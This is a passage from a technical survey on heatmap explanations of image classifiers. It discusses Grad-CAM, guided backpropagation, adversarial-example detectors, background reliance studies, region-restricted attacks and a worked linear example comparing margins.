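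On some networks, Grad-CAM is directly connected to distance in feature space. ResNet-50, for example, averages each channel over the grid to get one entry of the feature vector and then applies a linear layer, so the factor α_q is proportional to the weight of entry q in the class score. Without the ReLU, the values in a class's map add up to the class score minus its constant term. The difference between two classes' unclipped maps therefore splits the lead of one class over the other among the regions of the image, again without the constant terms. It shows which regions support the leading class and which support its rival, while the feature-space margin gives only the size of the lead relative to the weights.

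The map still describes one layer's activations. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM only to locate evidence, and warns that Grad-CAM does not measure the size of the gradient an attacker would follow or show that a region caused the prediction.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network's ReLU units. In an ordinary backward pass, a unit passes the gradient on if its input X was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the arriving gradient G to be positive:

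G passes if X > 0 and G > 0; otherwise the unit passes on 0.

This produces sharp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of any score. Because the method discards negative values at every layer, a pixel's value measures neither how fast the score would change with that pixel nor the pixel's share of the score.

Earlier work cited by Gu and Tresp had concluded that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision. Gu and Tresp found that the maps still contain some information about the class. They ran VGG16 on photographs containing several labelled objects and made one map for each object's class. The maps for any two classes were positive at almost exactly the same pixels. Their average values differed by 0% to 80%, but rescaling each map for display hides this difference.

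### Choosing the output to explain

A map for one class score shows where that score comes from. Gu and Tresp point out that this does not explain why the class won, because several classes can get their scores from the same pixels. Suppose a picture of a cat has a score of 20.0 for "cat" and 19.5 for "dog", both mostly from the fur. An attack lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, so "dog" now leads by 19.8 to 19.7. The lead of "cat" over "dog" has gone from 0.5 to −0.1, but neither score has changed by more than 2%, and the contribution map for either class may look the same as before.

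A map of the difference fᵢ − fⱼ is more useful for explaining vulnerability because it cancels evidence shared by the two classes, and an attacker only has to change which of the two scores is higher. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, this map equals the map for class i minus the map for class j, if the subtraction comes before any absolute values or clipping. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) likewise bases its class activation map on the model's full decision.

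After an attack, two images and two labels give four possible heatmaps. Researchers often compare the clean image's map for the old label with the attacked image's map for the new one. To find out how much of the difference comes from the label, they would also need the clean image's map for the new label.

The label affects the heatmap most in a model with two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Before clipping, the Grad-CAM map for one probability is the map for the other with every sign reversed. After clipping, regions that are bright for one class are blank for the other, so switching labels can invert the heatmap even if the image stays the same.

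A map can also explain a label that the attacker failed to produce. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* makes Grad-CAM maps for the attacker's chosen class whether or not the attack succeeds. When it fails, the maps show regions that support that class, though not strongly enough for the model to predict it.

### What comparisons have found

#### Photographs

Gu and Tresp attacked ImageNet photographs on VGG16 with the one-step attack, an iterative version of it and the Carlini–Wagner attack. With every existing heatmap method they tried, the maps for the predicted classes of the clean and attacked images looked the same. They argue that a heatmap should change when the decision changes, although one could see the lack of change as a strength, since the heatmap still highlights the object.

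Their own variant starts from the guided-backpropagation maps s for two classes, k and m. In each colour channel, it divides each map by the sum of its values and keeps the positive part of the difference:

max(0, sₖ/|sₖ| − sₘ/|sₘ|).

They divide by the sum rather than the largest value in a map because the largest value is often a noisy outlier. For a clean picture of a sheepdog, the new map highlighted the head, and after attacks it highlighted the background and parts of the body. For a picture of a vulture, the map still highlighted the head when an attack failed, but it highlighted the wings when an attack changed the network's answer to "kite".

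Some of this separation is built into the formula. A value that is positive for k minus m is negative for m minus k, so the maps for two labels of one image cannot overlap even when the underlying maps are nearly identical. Gu and Tresp therefore also altered the highlighted pixels of images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method. The network recovered more of its accuracy when they chose the pixels with their variant than with the other methods, which suggests that the small differences contain information about the error.

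In *Heat and Blur*, Brama and Grinshpoun (2020) obtained both heatmaps that changed after an attack and heatmaps that did not from VGG19. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a contribution method that passes the output back one layer at a time as "relevance" and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied. If two inputs supplied 3 and 1 of a unit's total, they receive three-quarters and one-quarter of its relevance.

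Brama and Grinshpoun used a version that contrasts the relevance of the chosen class with that of the other classes. The heatmaps of three attacked images resembled objects from the attacker's target class, even though that class was very different from the original. They infer that attacks can strengthen recognisable features of the target that were already weakly present. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, and Brama and Grinshpoun note that such methods do not always produce the expected maps.

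They then made ordinary relevance maps and kept only the pixels more than two standard deviations above the average, roughly the top 5%. These maps barely changed between output classes or after an attack, because the highest values stayed on the main object. Brama and Grinshpoun used the maps in a defence that blurs everything except those pixels. In one example, the network had labelled an attacked picture of a Rhodesian ridgeback dog "Egyptian cat", and the blurring restored the correct label.

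#### A few large changes or many small ones

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A pixel attack changes a few pixels strongly, while PGD changes every pixel slightly. Kotyan and Vargas made separate heatmaps for the true class and the wrong class, on the original and the attacked images.

The pixel attack hardly changed the heatmap for the true class. The heatmap for the wrong class changed much more, and its bright area moved towards or away from the altered pixels.

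PGD had a different effect. The pixel-level maps, made with guided backpropagation, spread out around the object for both classes. In Grad-CAM, the map for the wrong class, which the model now predicted, came to resemble the true class's map on the clean image, while the true class's own map was badly distorted. Kotyan and Vargas base these descriptions on a handful of pictures and take no measurements, so the descriptions are evidence that such patterns occur, but not that they are typical.

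*STROKE* (2026) reports a similar result for a sparse attack, which covers small parts of the picture, nominally 2%. On ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM maps for the new label often moved away from the object, though these are also selected examples.

#### Medical images

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) made heatmaps of clean images to explain vulnerability and of attacked images to explain the effects of an attack. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retina photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. A PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255 reduced accuracy from 91.0% to zero on the retina images, from 94.0% to zero on the X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on the skin images.

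They first made gradient maps of the loss on clean images. The maps of some medical images had much larger bright areas than those of ImageNet photographs. Ma and colleagues suggest that complex tissue textures make the loss sensitive to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, where small changes can alter the output. This explanation of vulnerability uses unaltered images, but its evidence is a few examples from different datasets and models. It does not show that, among retina photographs on one model, those with larger bright areas in their maps have smaller input margins.

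Ma and colleagues say texture is only part of the explanation. They give more weight to the size of the networks, which they consider too large for such simple tasks. When they changed medical images along two attack directions, the loss rose far more steeply than it did for natural images.

Ma and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps before and after attacks. In a natural photograph of a cat, the bright region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They used this difference to explain why detectors could easily recognise attacked medical images from their feature vectors, with an AUROC above 98 in every test.

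*Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) used the same three kinds of image and got different results for the same architecture. In ResNet-50 models, attacks left the Grad-CAM maps of skin and retina images unchanged. The chest X-ray maps sometimes changed a great deal, but only when the attack succeeded. In InceptionResNetV2 models, attacks often nearly inverted the skin and retina maps but changed the X-ray maps less.

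Wasserman takes the inverted maps as a sign that the model was focusing on the wrong regions. But a change of label is enough to invert the map in a two-class model, as shown above. It could also explain the shift away from the lesion in Ma and colleagues' two-class models, if the map after the attack was made for the new label. In both cases, comparing that map with the new label's map on the clean image would show whether the change of label alone accounts for the difference.

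### Why these findings are compatible

The studies measured different things. Brama and Grinshpoun found that, on one network, a map of where the values are high stayed on the object while a map of small differences between classes moved. Kotyan and Vargas's pixel attack left one label's map almost unchanged but altered the other's. Sparse and dense attacks had different effects, and Wasserman's results show that the architecture matters even for images of the same kind.

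A heatmap can also change for reasons unrelated to the decision. In networks built from ReLU units, the scores are made of flat pieces joined at edges, and the gradient is constant on each piece. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that crossing an edge can change the gradient abruptly while the score barely moves. Suppose a score is the larger of two pixel values, 0.501 and 0.500. The gradient map highlights only the first pixel. If the second pixel rises by 0.002, the highlight moves entirely to it, but the score rises by only 0.001.

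Random noise is a useful comparison because it seldom changes the label. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet pictures with adversarial changes and with Gaussian noise of the same average and standard deviation. For each VGG-16 layer, they measured how similar the altered pictures' heatmaps were to those of the clean pictures. The heatmaps used only the signs of the loss gradients with respect to a layer's weights, unlike standard Grad-CAM.

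Random noise and adversarial changes both altered the heatmaps, but adversarial changes altered them more, especially in the first layers of the network's fourth and fifth blocks. Renkhoff and colleagues called a layer compromised if its heatmap changed by more than the median change under random noise. Some adversarial examples fooled the network while compromising few layers or none, so a wrong label doesn't require a compromised layer. A compromised layer also doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because by this definition half of the images with random noise compromise a typical layer.

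Heatmaps also show only where something changed, not which pattern the network found or missed there. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) searched for a small set of neurons that was enough to preserve the network's prediction for each image. They compared the sets for a clean panda, an attacked panda that the network labelled a monkey, and ordinary monkeys. In the attacked picture, some neurons failed to detect the outline of one of the panda's ears, and others wrongly detected a monkey's face. A heatmap could have highlighted the panda's head in both panda pictures without revealing either error.

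### Recognising an attacked input

Differences between the heatmaps of clean and attacked images can help a detector decide whether someone has tampered with an input. Explaining why a clean image is vulnerable is a different task, because it requires distinguishing unaltered images that an attack can succeed on from those that it cannot.

#### Measuring how the heatmap reacts to noise

PASA, the detector that Bhusal and colleagues developed, adds random noise to an input x to get x′ and measures two changes:

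δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁ and δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁,

where Z is the list of class scores and IG is the Integrated Gradients map. It flags the input if either change is on the wrong side of a threshold learned from 5,000 clean images. On MNIST, attacked images reacted more strongly to noise than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they reacted less, which Bhusal and colleagues attribute to attacks that had moved them far from the decision boundary.

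The table gives AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance. The averages cover all attacks, including some with ℓ∞ budgets as large as 64/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, works like PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby. Here BIM ran for 10 steps and PGD for 40.

| Dataset and model | PGD, 8/255 | BIM, 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 62 | 58 | 83 |
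| CIFAR-10, VGG | 74 | 66 | 82 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83 | 75 | 98 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 60 | 92 | 81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 98 | 51 | 87 | 87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 97 | 37 | 95 | 79 |

PASA had a better average result than four other detectors on every CIFAR and ImageNet model, but its performance varied widely by attack. On the ImageNet ResNet, it detected PGD images almost perfectly but did worse than chance on BIM images with the same perturbation budget. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was only 59 against an ℓ2 version of PGD that made much smaller changes.

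An attacker who knows about the detector can also weaken it. Bhusal and colleagues changed the attack so that it kept both the class scores and the heatmap close to those of the clean image. Every attacked image still fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and PASA's AUROC fell from 98 to 69. The changed attack took about 28 seconds per image, up from 0.065 seconds.

The heatmap contributes more to some of these results than to others. In the single-layer formula, the change in Integrated Gradients is tied to the change in the output, so the two measurements partly overlap. On the CIFAR-10 VGG network, the scores alone worked better than the heatmap alone, while on ImageNet the combination was clearly better than either. A detector can also work without the classifier's heatmap. *FeatureLens* (2025) classifies images by 37 measurements and relies mainly on those that describe the images' frequencies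 and gradients.

#### Masking the highest-scoring pixels

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used Integrated Gradients to find the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. They turned these pixels black and checked whether the label changed. They hypothesized that a wrong label depends on few pixels, so an attacked image should lose its label sooner than a clean one. The table shows how many images changed label.

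| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| One-step attack | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |

The test separates the groups, but a third of the clean ImageNet pictures would set off a false alarm. If one picture in 100 were attacked and the test caught three-quarters of the attacks, it would raise more than 40 false alarms for each attack caught.

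On ImageNet, the two minimum-change attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, have the highest rates. Their images may lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change restores the original label. Masking the same number of random pixels would show whether using a heatmap to choose the pixels makes a difference.

The choice of pixels seems more important for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that make a network give a chosen label. Most of the highest-scoring pixels were on the patch. Among pictures on which the patch had fooled the network, masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 99.7% for a banana patch, 98.1% for a toaster patch and 99.2% for a baseball patch.

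The clean images in this experiment are the most relevant to vulnerability. In a 224-by-224 picture, 0.4% is about 200 pixels, and masking them changed the label of some photographs but not others. If the photographs whose labels changed also had smaller input margins, masking would give a heatmap-based measure of vulnerability that requires no attack. Jha and colleagues do not report this comparison. The masking results and the margins would probably not agree perfectly, because masking completely removes the pixels that contributed most, while an attacker slightly changes the pixels to which the lead is most sensitive.

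## Testing whether a decision rests on the object or the background

People can disagree about whether a heatmap for a picture of a ship is brighter on the hull or on the water. An object mask, which marks the pixels of the labelled object, lets a program calculate how much of the heatmap lies on that object. Researchers can also alter the object and the background separately and record how the classifier's answers change. The results of these alterations can contradict the heatmap. Neither approach measures the input margin.

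### Scoring a heatmap against an object mask

The simplest score is the share of the heatmap's total that lies on the object. If sᵢ is the heatmap value of pixel i, and mᵢ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share is

Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) calls this saliency precision. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses a rectangular box around the object instead of a mask, and notes that a mask would be more accurate because a box also contains some background.

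The share of the heatmap's total value that falls on the object means little without the object's area. If the object covers 60% of the picture, a heatmap with the same value at every pixel scores 60%. *Score-CAM* therefore left out pictures in which the object filled more than half the frame. Another solution is to compare the heatmap's average value on the object with its average on the background.

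The pointing game uses only the heatmap's brightest pixel. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) counted a hit if that pixel was on the object or within 15 pixels of it. On two collections of everyday photographs, VOC07 and COCO, gradient maps from GoogLeNet scored 79.3% and 42.6%, while always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% and 27.7%. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a heatmap can score well just because its brightest pixel is near the centre. On a harder subset of VOC07, where the objects were small and each picture contained at least one other kind of object, the gradient maps scored 61.4% and the centre 42.6%.

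Changing the score can also reverse the ranking of two heatmap methods. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary heatmap for a class with a contrastive version that subtracts the evidence against the class. On GoogLeNet, the contrastive map had a pointing accuracy of 85.1% on VOC07, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary map. But when the maps were used to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive map had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary one. The contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

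A classifier may need only part of an object to recognize it, so Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object to scores that reward a heatmap for covering the whole object. They prefer to measure whether most of the heatmap's total value, or most of its highest-ranked pixels, fall on the object.

#### Positive and negative values

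Contribution maps have negative values wherever a pixel counts against the class, and the object's share of the total depends on how the score counts these values. Suppose the object pixels contribute 6 in total, some background pixels contribute 5 and others −5. With signed values, the object's share is 6/6, or 100%. If only positive values count, it is 6/11, or 55%. With absolute values, it is 6/16, or 38%. The signed share can exceed 100% if the background counts against the class overall.

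Published scores treat negative values differently. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) counts only positive values and gives a score of zero to any map that has none. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) includes a score that divides the sum of the positive values inside the box by the sum of the absolute values there. That score measures how consistently the object counts in favour of the class, but not how much evidence lies outside the box. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging over a region. If the rescaling moves the lowest value to 0, a pixel with no effect can end up with a positive score.

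Absolute values suit a sensitivity map because an attacker can exploit a negative gradient as easily as a positive one, by brightening the pixel instead of darkening it. Signed values suit a contribution map meant to divide up the class score, but they can hide large background contributions that cancel out.

#### What a low score means

A low score on the object can mean that the classifier used the background or that the heatmap is wrong, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers who use masks to compare heatmap methods assume that the classifier relies on the object, while those who use masks to find out what the classifier relies on assume that the heatmap is accurate.

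One of Zhang and colleagues' maps for "sink" highlighted the tap, and they counted it as a failure. Taps and sinks usually appear together, so the map could equally be correct if the classifier recognises sinks by their taps. Arras and colleagues consider localisation scores unreliable on natural photographs for the same reason. They cite classifiers that miss a cow on a beach and detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Their own test uses computer-generated objects on a plain grey surface, where the background contains no evidence about the answer. This makes it a better test of heatmap methods, but it cannot show whether a classifier of photographs relies on backgrounds.

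### Removing and replacing the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of test pictures to measure directly how much classifiers rely on the background. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and took 450 test photographs from each. They used a program called GrabCut to separate the objects from their backgrounds, and removed bad cut-outs by hand. They then pasted each object onto other backgrounds or onto black. For the background-only pictures, they covered the rectangle around the object with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene.

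The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same number of pictures. One learned from ordinary photographs. The other learned from objects pasted onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, so the background did not help it predict the label.

| Test pictures | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 86.0% | 73.2% |
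| Object on another background of its own class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background of one fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The first network lost 12.2 points of accuracy when an object moved to another background of its own class. The new background still fit the right answer, so much of this loss probably comes from the editing, which leaves rough edges around the objects. The network lost another 20.2 points when the background came from a random class. Xiao and colleagues call this second loss the background gap. It is the better measure of reliance on the background because both sets of pictures contain the same editing flaws. The second network had practically no gap, but it was less accurate on unaltered photographs, where the background is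 useful evidence.

The gap depends heavily on the training data. It was 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained on about four times as many photographs of the nine classes, and 6.0 points for one trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more pictures explained much of the difference. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites later work in which the training data influenced reliance on such cues more than the training method did.

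The first network was more accurate with objects on black than on random backgrounds. Black removes evidence from the background, while a random background usually adds evidence for a wrong class. But a black background is also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the black itself may cause a wrong answer. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each object on black, on white and on random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. An error that occurs on all three is less likely to be caused by the peculiarities of one background.

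Background-only pictures have a similar weakness. The filled-in box can still reveal the object's size and outline, which help predict the class. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on objects against black labelled 22.6% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Some of the 40.5% in the table may therefore come from traces of the object.

#### Results for single images

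To sort individual photographs, Xiao and colleagues compared the network's predictions for the original photograph, the object on a random background and the background alone. They classed a photograph as background-dependent if the network labelled the original correctly but made a mistake after the background changed. For the network trained on ordinary pictures, about 35% of the photographs were background-dependent. In another 3%, the original background caused an error, and the network labelled the object correctly only on a new background.

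The 35% is probably too high. Editing alone reduced accuracy, and a random background can make a network misclassify an object it would have classified correctly with no background. The method is still useful for diagnosis because it gives a result for each photograph, which an average gap does not. If the object alone is not enough for the network to choose the right label, one might expect the correct class to have only a small lead over the rival class. Checking this would require measuring the input margins of the photographs in each group.

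Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background had this effect on 52% of non-insect objects. These backgrounds are adversarial in the sense that the researchers chose them to cause errors, but replacing a background changes many pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. The network can fail this test on an object whose original photograph has a large input margin.

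#### Where in the network the reliance arises

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same pictures to test whether such networks fail to learn the object or merely give the background too much weight. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 92% of the objects on black backgrounds and 86% of those on random backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer, on objects with random backgrounds, significantly improved both figures.

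The feature vector therefore already contained evidence about the object, but the last layer had not made the best use of it. Retraining the last layer moves the decision boundary without changing any feature vectors, so an image may lie close to the boundary in feature space partly because of the weight the last layer gives to its background.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Noise disturbs a region without deleting it. Moayeri and colleagues collected object masks for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a dataset they call RIVAL10. From each test photograph x they made two noisy versions,

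x + n ⊙ m and x + n ⊙ (1 − m),

where n is random noise and m is the object mask. The first version has noise only on the object and the second only on the background.

A model that tolerates noise well will lose little accuracy in either case, which makes raw differences hard to compare. Moayeri and colleagues therefore defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) as

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

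Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā their average. The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. The RFS is 0.33 both when a_bg is 80% and a_fg is 60% (0.20 / 0.60) and when they are 95% and 90% (0.05 / 0.15). A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct class gives a value for a single image.

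They tested each model at seven noise levels, with ten random draws per level. To give all the models the same task, they kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained a new last layer for the ten classes.

Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but models differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, well below standard ResNets, and the perturbation budget used in their training made little difference. These robust networks were also among those that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which is consistent with their low RFS. Sensitivity also varied by class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the object.

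When every pixel gets equally strong noise, the larger region changes more in total. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests with noise of the same ℓ2 norm in both regions and found nearly identical trends. Even the weakest noise in the main tests had a standard deviation of 30/255, almost four times the usual ℓ∞ budget for attacks on CIFAR-10. Random changes also tend to cancel out, so low sensitivity to background noise does not guarantee that an attacker would gain little by changing the background.

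#### Whether heatmaps predicted the measured sensitivity

Moayeri and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for the same models and measured how well the bright regions overlapped with the object masks. Average overlap was similar across models despite the large differences in RFS. None of the other scores they tried, including the share of the heatmap on the object, clearly separated the models. Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS but high overlap. Anyone who ranked the models by their heatmaps would have missed their sensitivity to the background.

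The heatmaps were more useful for comparing classes. By most scores, heatmaps for ships and birds had low overlap with the object, in line with the noise tests. The photographs with the lowest values also showed that the models were using water and coasts to recognise ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders to recognise birds. This result also depended on the score. When Moayeri and colleagues measured how much of the object the brightest pixels covered, instead of how much of the brightness lay on the object, birds and ships scored high. They attribute this to that score's bias towards small objects.

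These are averages over many images. A link across classes does not show that, among photographs of ships, those with less of their heatmap on the hull are more sensitive to changes in the water.

### Background reliance and vulnerability

The low RFS of robust ResNets suggests that a classifier that relies on backgrounds need not be easier to attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examined this question with 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained to resist ℓ2 attacks and half ℓ∞ attacks. On Xiao and colleagues' images, nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger background gap than the standard network of the same architecture. Changing the background class lowered the accuracy of one ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Xiao and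 colleagues had also found that robust training did not help to close the gap.

The explanation comes from a linear model. An attacker with budget ε can shift the output by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights, so adversarial training favours weights with a small dual norm. Suppose one object feature and three background features always have equal values in ordinary data. The model's output on that data is the same whether it gives the object feature a weight of 1 or gives all four features a weight of 0.25. For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so including the background halves the attacker's maximum effect. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases.

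The same theory fits the weaker results for ℓ∞ training. It predicts that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the background only if background features vary on a larger scale than object features, so that a change of a given size disturbs the background features less. Real background features overlap with object features and are not perfectly correlated with them, so the linear model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

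In another experiment, the researchers gave CIFAR-10 images an artificial cue by slightly strengthening the red channel in most images of five classes and the green channel in most images of the other five. The more reliably the colour predicted the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same cue. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as it did on clean images. The cue is contrived, but relying on something other than the object clearly made images harder to attack here.

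### Attacks confined to one region

Restricting an attack to the object or to the background tests more directly where an image is vulnerable. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked three networks per dataset this way, using 500 CIFAR-10 images or 420 ImageNet images for each network. Each attack could change one pixel to any colour. A search program generated many candidate pixels and colours, kept the ones that most reduced the probability of the correct class, and ignored changes outside the permitted region. The table gives the share of images for which the search found a change that made the network choose a wrong label.

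| Network | Dataset | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Restricting the attack to the object hardly reduced its success, while restricting it to the background reduced its success by at least a third. The ImageNet results involve few images. For ResNet-50, the last two figures correspond to 13 and 4 images.

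The results also indicate how much the two kinds of vulnerability overlap. Each pixel is either on the object or in the background, so if the search had found every successful pixel, the images broken "anywhere" would be exactly those broken in at least one region. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the rates for the object (41.6%) and the background (18.2%) add up to 59.8%, which is 16.4 points more than the 43.4% for "anywhere". If the search was complete, those 16.4 points are the images that one pixel in either region could break, or about nine in ten of the images that one background pixel could break.

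But the search missed some successful changes, so its figures are lower bounds. With five pixels in the background, it succeeded on 48.2% of images on this network, fewer than the 51.4% with three. When Wang and colleagues instead aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn and counted an image if any attempt succeeded, the five-pixel figure rose to 66.8%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regions with more meaningful content are more vulnerable, but they did not adjust for the area of the two regions. A larger region gives the attacker more pixels to choose from, and more of the search program's candidates land in it. Comparing each object with a random patch of background of the same size would remove this difference. The result also applies only to attacks that make a few large changes. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel slightly, so many weak background pixels can together matter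 more than a few strong ones on the object.

*Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020) combines heatmaps and attacks without using an object mask. It calls a pixel useful if a class activation map gives it a high value, and vulnerable if an attack changes it by more than a threshold. This divides a picture into four regions. As a defence, it proposes blanking out the region that is vulnerable but not useful. The division separates importance from exposure to attack, but the size of a change is a poor measure of its effect. The one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so a threshold would mark nearly all of them or none. Multiplying each change by the gradient would give a better estimate of how much that pixel contributed to the attack.

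### Three images compared

All these quantities can be calculated exactly in a small example. A picture has 100 pixels, 20 in the object and 80 in the background, each with a value from 0 to 1. A linear classifier gives each object pixel a weight of 0.5, 40 of the background pixels a weight of 0.05 each, and the other 40 a weight of −0.05 each. The logit margin is the weighted sum of the pixel values, minus 4, and the label changes when the margin falls below zero.

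In image A, the object pixels are 0.8, the background pixels with positive weights are 0.50, and those with negative weights are 0.40. The object contributes 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 to the logit margin and the background contributes 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the margin is 8 + 0.2 − 4 = 4.2. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every pixel by t lowers this margin by 14t, 10t from the object and 4t from the background. The input margin is therefore 4.2/14 = 0.30.

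Image B has a fainter object, with pixels of 0.4, and background pixels of 0.50 and 0.36. The object contributes 4 to the evidence and the background contributes 0.28, which gives a logit margin of 0.28 and an input margin of 0.28/14 = 0.02. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), B is vulnerable and A is not.

B's object supplies most of the evidence, but the small remainder from the background decides the label. In a gradient-times-input map of B, the object accounts for 93% (4/4.28) of the signed total, 80% of the positive total and 70% of the absolute total. All three scores make the decision seem to depend mainly on the object, yet setting the background to zero leaves a logit margin of exactly zero, a tie between the two classes. Any other uniform background also gives a tie, because the background's positive and negative weights cancel.

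Neither result shows where image B is vulnerable. The object pixels account for 10/14, or 71%, of the attack's effect. An attacker restricted to the object needs a change of 0.028, compared with 0.07 for one restricted to the background. The attack's effect divides the same way for image A, because the weights are the same, but no valid change to the background alone can alter A's label.

Image C requires a classifier that is not linear everywhere. Suppose the classifier behaves as described around A and B, but the background gradients around C are 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.05 and −0.05. C has the same evidence as A, 8 from the object and 0.2 from the background, so it has the same logit margin of 4.2. Moving every pixel by t now lowers the logit margin by 50t, so the input margin is 4.2/50 = 0.084, and 80% of the drop comes from the background pixels.

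The table also gives the distance to the boundary in feature space, where the two features are the object evidence and the background evidence. The logit margin is the sum of these features minus 4, so the ℓ2 distance is the logit margin divided by √2. The heatmap shares are for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, which gives the same result as gradient times input for A and B. The shares for C are based on the assumption that a black background supplies no evidence.

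| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4.2 | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| Feature-space margin | 2.97 | 0.20 | 2.97 |
| Signed heatmap share on the object | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Logit margin with a black background | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Share of the attack's effect through the object | 71% | 71% | 20% |
| ℓ∞ input margin | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.084 |

The feature-space margin correctly identifies B as the most vulnerable image. C's label changes after a perturbation less than a third as large as A's, but the margin, the contribution map and the removal test all fail to distinguish the two images. The sum of the gradients' absolute values, without rescaling, does distinguish them. So does an attack confined to the background, which changes C's label at 0.105 and never changes A's.

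## Telling predictive patterns from flaws of one trained model

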